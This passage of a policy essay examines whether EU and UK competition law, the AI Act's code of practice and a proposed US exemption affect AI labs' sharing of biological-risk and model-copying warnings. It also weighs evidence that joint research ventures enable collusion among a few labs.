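Companies used to notify their agreements to the Commission and wait for an individual exemption, as the washing-machine makers did, but the EU ended that system in 2004. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe therefore has no waiver to grant, and that the only soft safe harbor for competitors' standards covers sustainability.

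This assessment is right about exemptions but too pessimistic about the other options. The guidelines' conditions for ordinary technical standards work much like a safe harbor. The Commission can also issue an informal guidance letter on a new legal question. It published two in July 2025, one about port operators jointly buying electric equipment and the other about carmakers jointly negotiating patent licenses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it gave makers of generic medicines a comfort letter for cooperation to address shortages.

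A guidance letter does not bind courts, but the Commission will normally not fine a company that relied on one in good faith. As in the US, labs should ask for guidance on a whole system for sending warnings. The Commission is revising the regulation that governs how it enforces Article 101, and labs could ask for a faster procedure during the revision.

### What the AI Act's code asks labs to share

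The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already written much of what Amodei was requesting into law.

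The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must make a first report within 10 days of learning that a model may be linked to a death, or within 15 days if it may be linked to serious harm to someone's health.

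Developers do not have to tell one another about biological risks. The code's introduction recognizes the value of sharing test methods and of agreements to share information about serious risks, but adds that these must comply with EU law, which includes Article 101. The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which generally involve actual harm. If testers find a broken biological filter before anyone exploits it, they may not have to report it under that duty, even though that is the best time to warn others.

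The Commission has only recently begun to enforce the Act against these developers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at labs as the first test of that enforcement. The AI Office could become a useful intermediary if it passed on what it learned about a flaw without naming the lab, but the code does not commit it to doing so.

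### The United Kingdom

British law closely follows Article 101, including the four conditions, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it separately. The two systems often reach similar results. In April 2025 the CMA and the Commission both fined carmakers that had agreed not to advertise how far their cars exceeded the minimum standard for recycling, and penalized trade associations that had taken part. By the same logic, labs should not agree, through the Frontier Model Forum or otherwise, to keep quiet about whose biological safeguards are best.

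The CMA is more willing than the Commission to answer questions informally. Under its open-door policy for environmental agreements, companies can describe a plan and get the CMA's early view of it. The CMA does not expect to fine companies that raise their plans with it, disclose the relevant facts and follow its advice. It has published its answers to the Fairtrade Foundation and the conservation charity WWF, among others. The policy does not cover biological weapons, but in 2023 the CMA said it would not prioritize investigating drug companies that negotiated with one another, under set conditions, to make combined treatments available to patients. It could issue a similar statement on sharing warnings about biological risks without new legislation.

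Neither kind of CMA guidance would stop a private lawsuit. British ministers, however, can exclude an agreement from the law altogether for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In March 2020 they did this for supermarkets, which could then share information about stock levels and coordinate deliveries, but not discuss prices. Ministers could write a similar order for labs that share technical warnings about biological misuse, and have it ready before the first urgent flaw is found.

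## Is antitrust law really what keeps labs from sharing?

A ministerial order in Britain, a business review letter or S. 5105 would lead labs to share more only if competition law is holding them back now. Fear of the law seems to make labs more cautious, especially about unreleased models and joint action. It does much less to explain why labs don't share more ordinary biological warnings, some of which members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange. Most of the evidence comes from people who want more legal protection for labs.

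### What labs and their lawyers report

Labs have asked for clearer rules for years. ICLE quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity about antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action. These requests show that labs would like more certainty, but not that any lab held back a particular warning for lack of it, since most companies would accept legal protection whether or not they needed it.

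In the Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane also describe how the deterrent might work inside a company. An engineer who finds a problem that affects other labs' models has to ask a lawyer before contacting those labs. The answer depends on details and takes time, so a busy engineer may not bother to ask. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and blaming the lawyers is more comfortable than admitting that the company would rather not help a rival.

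In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, labs' in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The agencies issued no such guidance, and that December they withdrew their existing guidelines. Yet in March 2025 the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

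The prediction was therefore too pessimistic about cooperation in general. It may still be right about ordinary employees, because a formal arrangement between companies does not mean an engineer can call a friend at another lab about a broken filter. The timing also suggests that the old guidelines mattered less to labs than their defenders claim, although the Forum had begun working on the agreement long before the agencies withdrew them.

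OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare suggested that antitrust concerns may have been one reason. But letting a competitor test an unreleased model also gives it a preview of the lab's next product, which the lab would want to avoid even without antitrust law.

One of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, thinking it wrong to clutter the law with special exceptions, but conceded that doing without one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct". That concession is some of the more convincing testimony because it comes from an opponent. If Miller is right that labs have more legal room to share than the debate suggests, some of their caution comes from misjudging the law, which guidance could correct more easily than a statute could.

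### Copied models: the best-documented case

The clearest example is distillation, where a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies doing this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, and indicated that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation.

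Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress more detail on June 4. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He declined to advocate specific policy measures, but the request still came from a body that the largest labs fund.

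Meserole went further under oath, saying that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying distillation (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, and that the information needed for a response was scattered across many companies.

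To identify distillation, labs could compare suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, their behavior and hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints that reveal matches without revealing the text. Meserole did not say which ways of countering distillation the members had avoided discussing. If labs agreed to ban the same accounts or restrict access to new models, they would be taking something away from customers, which antitrust law is supposed to make competitors hesitate to do. But labs could also have discussed technical defenses for each to adopt or reject on its own, and if lawyers prevented that conversation, the fear of antitrust did harm.

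The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats did not solve the problem. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank, explains that the statement does not cover information that reveals business details or could affect prices. Reports about distillation may contain a lot of data about users, which is uncomfortably close to the kind of information the statement excludes.

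The government has been slow to offer an alternative. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a center through which AI companies could share threats with one another and with officials. In February 2026 a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up.

The Justice Department also passed up a chance to reassure the labs. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then its antitrust chief, declined to discuss the distillation project specifically and said only that "it's certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

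This is good evidence that the labs' antitrust worries are sincere. Copying costs every lab money, so they had an obvious commercial reason to cooperate, and a secret wish to avoid helping rivals is a poor explanation for their caution.

It is weaker evidence about biological warnings, because a report on distillation describes customers and how they use a product, whereas a report on a broken filter need not mention any customer. The Frontier Model Forum's members had also shared jailbreaks before the distillation project became public, according to its February 2026 *Progress Update*, though it is unclear how much of this concerned biology. Labs may well be less afraid of the law when sharing biological warnings than when discussing distillation. But they also have less to gain, since most of the benefit of preventing an attack goes to the public.

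### Has anyone been punished for a safety warning?

Schnabel and Crane cite no enforcement action against companies for a genuine exchange of safety warnings. The closest cases, against American and German carmakers, were about holding back cleaner technology. The Justice Department also approved the cyber-threat exchanges it reviewed in 2000 and 2014.

These cases suggest that a lab that sends only technical warnings faces little risk from the agencies. They are less informative about private lawsuits, which the agencies cannot prevent. The small number of cases is only moderately reassuring, because lawyers may have stopped some exchanges before anyone could challenge them.

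### Obstacles that an exemption would not remove

Even with complete antitrust immunity, a lab would have other reasons to keep a biological warning to itself.

Trade secrets are another reason labs may not share. To explain how a filter failed, a lab may have to reveal how it works, and it may consider a good filter a commercial advantage. In written testimony to the Senate, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) warned against letting companies use this concern as an excuse. She argued that the high stakes of AI require companies to share information that helps governments and the public reduce the risks.

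Liability may worry lawyers as much as antitrust does. Suppose a lab warns its rivals in March that its biological filter has a flaw, someone exploits the flaw in April, and the lab finishes its repair in May. The victims' lawyers could use the March warning to show that the lab knew about the danger and kept selling the model. A rival that received the warning and did nothing would have the same problem. The detailed records that help a lab defend itself in an antitrust case could hurt it in a liability suit. S. 5105 would not protect labs from these suits, because it covers only antitrust claims.

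A lab may also hesitate to report a flaw to the government if a journalist, a competitor or an attacker could later request the document. Meserole asked officials to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered.

**The danger of spreading hazardous information** would also remain, since each additional recipient could leak it. Limiting the number of recipients conflicts with the usual antitrust advice to open an exchange to all qualified competitors. A lab that wants to protect the details of a dangerous failure may have a good reason to tell only two rivals, but a third that it left out could suspect the others of conspiring against it.

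**Export controls** can apply to technical information as well as goods, and US rules can treat sharing such information with a foreign employee as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other leading labs employ many researchers from abroad. Most descriptions of a broken filter probably need no export license, but a lawyer might take days to confirm that for one that includes biological details.

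Classification could cause a similar delay. At the June hearing, the subcommittee's chairman described a new executive order requiring officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities. If officials tested biological capabilities the same way, a lab might learn that its model was dangerous but be unable to tell a rival's engineers if they lacked security clearances.

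Finally, Schnabel and Crane consider antitrust a central factor but concede that **competitive pressure and personal rivalries** may also limit cooperation. A lab with a strong filter can win customers when a competitor's filter fails in public. Labs have some interest in preventing that failure, because an attack could damage the whole industry, but S. 5105 would not require them to share what they know.

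Nobody has measured how much each obstacle matters. One way to find out would be to compare what labs tell each other with what they tell the government, since reporting to the government carries little antitrust risk. According to Meserole, many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to US agencies. If labs reported flaws freely to officials but told their rivals very little, antitrust law or rivalry would be the likely reason. If they rarely told officials either, liability and secrecy would be better explanations. Labs and agencies could make this comparison possible by publishing the number of reports without their contents.

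### Do joint research projects help companies collude?

Critics of an antitrust exemption worry that safety talks will turn into collusion. The best statistical evidence on this comes from research joint ventures, in which companies share the costs or results of research.

*Collusion through Joint R&D*, by Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts (2014), studies ventures that companies had reported under the American research statute, which labs could also use for a common biological test. The paper treats a fall in the members' market share as a sign of collusion. If the members use a venture to raise prices together, some customers will leave for companies outside it, whereas if the venture makes them more efficient, they should be able to cut prices and win customers.

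The economists corrected for companies' choices about which ventures to join and how much to spend on research, since those choices could distort a simple comparison. They found that large networks of direct competitors, linked through several ventures at once, tended to produce collusive results that harmed consumers. Ventures between companies that did not compete with each other made those companies more efficient.

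*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, a working paper by Michelle Sovinsky and Eric Helland, uses a 1993 change in the Justice Department's leniency policy to examine why companies join research ventures. The change made it easier for the first cartel member who confessed to escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier but did not change the scientific benefits of working together, so a company that joined ventures purely for the research should have ignored the new policy.

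Sovinsky and Helland combined data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 with companies' financial records. They estimated that the policy had reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 34% among telecommunications companies, 33% among computer and semiconductor makers and 27% among oil refiners. These large effects suggest that some companies had valued the ventures partly as a way to collude.

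Neither study observed a secret agreement, so both had to infer collusion from companies' behavior. A market share can fall for other reasons, such as a research project that fails. Telecommunications and computing also changed in many other ways in the 1990s, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the leniency policy.

Other research is more favorable to cooperation. ICLE cites a theoretical model by Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang in which cooperating on research can increase total welfare. It also cites studies of European manufacturers that link cooperation to higher research spending. But the model assumes that companies keep competing when they sell their products, an assumption that the other two studies call into question. The link found among European manufacturers may arise because companies that already spend heavily on research find it easier to attract partners.

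This research gives little reason to fear a single, narrow project. The danger seems greatest when direct competitors have many overlapping ties, as the leading labs increasingly do. Six of them meet through the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and three labs reportedly plan a standards body. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

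The market-share test might not detect collusion among the labs. It depends on customers being able to switch to a company outside the venture. If every leading lab colluded, many customers would have no better alternative, and market shares might hardly change.

### What could go wrong in a market of a few labs

Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, argued in March 2026 that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted at least five frontier labs and said that one lab's model overtook another's on some test every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). By contrast, the law journal article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a small and entrenched oligopoly that controls the technology that AI applications depend on.

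Five labs can compete fiercely and still be few enough to collude. In a simple textbook model, *n* equal companies share a cartel's profit. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, and then the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. Let *d* be the value that each company places today on a dollar of profit one period later. If the cartel's total profit is $1 per period, staying loyal is worth (1/*n*) / (1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 1. Companies therefore stay loyal if

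*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*d* must be at least 0.75 for four labs, but it would have had to be at least about 0.94 for the 18 box makers in *Container*, so a cartel is easier to sustain with fewer members.

A cartel is also easier to sustain when its members can detect cheating quickly. Suppose four labs value a dollar of profit a year from now at 70 cents, because a new model may have displaced them by then. If cheating goes unnoticed for a year, *d* is 0.70 and the cartel fails. If the labs regularly exchange test scores from unreleased models and can spot a cheater within three months, *d* rises to 0.70^(1/4), or about 0.91, and the cartel holds.

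These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. For example, it ignores the possibility that a lab that pulls ahead will stay ahead, which would make cheating more tempting. But it shows how exchanging test scores could help labs collude on the pace of improvement. Sharing a description of a broken filter wouldn't help them do this, because they couldn't tell from it how fast anyone is improving.

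#### Slower improvement

The most direct harm would be slower progress on features that have nothing to do with biology. If labs agree to hold back their models until they have repaired their biological filters, they also delay the release of better programming and translation tools. They could agree to a delay for good reasons and then find it convenient to let it continue.

#### Common limits that suit incumbents

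Labs could also agree on reasonable-sounding safeguards that their competitors cannot use. For example, labs that sell access to closed models could easily follow a rule that every biologically capable model must run behind an outside filter. An open-weight developer could not, because it does not control the copies of its model. Users can also cheaply retrain those copies to answer questions that the model used to refuse.

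Such a rule would remove both a real danger and some of the leading labs' cheapest competitors. At the June hearing, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, testified that American businesses use Chinese open-weight models because they perform best among open models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge.

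The warnings may still be true, but that conflict of interest is a good reason to keep the labs from writing the rule themselves. An independent body could ask what abilities a model has and whether its developer has other ways to limit them, such as removing hazardous biology from the training data. An open-weight developer might be able to pass such a test.

#### Excluding smaller developers

Smaller developers could lose out even if nobody planned to exclude them. Schnabel and Crane note that no startup belongs to the Forum. A startup that receives no warnings will take longer to find flaws in its models, so they may look less safe than those of the large labs. Business customers might then avoid it, and the large labs could cite its poor record as a reason to keep it out of the Forum.

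### The argument over an exemption

Not all opponents of an exemption object to safety talks. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still want a structure for such talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

The law professor Zephyr Teachout is more hostile, arguing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies announce that their products could cause mass destruction and then ask for solutions that would free them from ordinary law. These include immunity from rules against collusion, a regulator of their own, and federal limits on state laws. FTC chairman Ferguson has also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

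Teachout's point about the combination of requests is strong, because a company that asked only for permission to share technical warnings would be much easier to believe. But the argument is weaker against S. 5105's protection for exchanging information, which sets up no regulator and covers only antitrust claims.

Supporters reply that a well-written rule can separate cartels from useful cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute takes this argument from Abbott and hopes a safe harbor would also reduce the need for heavy-handed regulation. That hope is unlikely to reassure critics like Teachout, who want the government to impose more rules on the labs. Schnabel and Crane rely on the safeguards in S. 5105 and would object that structured talks leave labs exposed to private lawsuits.

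One of the Chamber's experts had a different reason for supporting special treatment. Without an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, the expert argued, "we risk a slippery slope". If officials quietly tolerate some agreements between labs, companies may keep testing how far they can go, whereas a written rule at least sets a limit.

The supporters' argument is strong for technical warnings, because a judge can read a notice about a broken filter and see whether it contains prices or release dates. It is much weaker for joint delays and agreed limits. A delay meant to protect the public can look identical from outside to one meant to protect profits, since the labs stop selling something for a while in both cases. To tell them apart, a judge would have to assess the labs' motives or the size of the danger, and the labs control most of the evidence about both.

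Congress or the agencies could therefore protect technical warnings first and measure the effect. If the Forum published how many biological warnings its members exchanged before and after the change, a large increase would suggest that fear of antitrust had been a serious obstacle. If the number barely changed, Congress would have less reason to grant the broader exemption, and more reason to look at liability or to require labs to report what they find.
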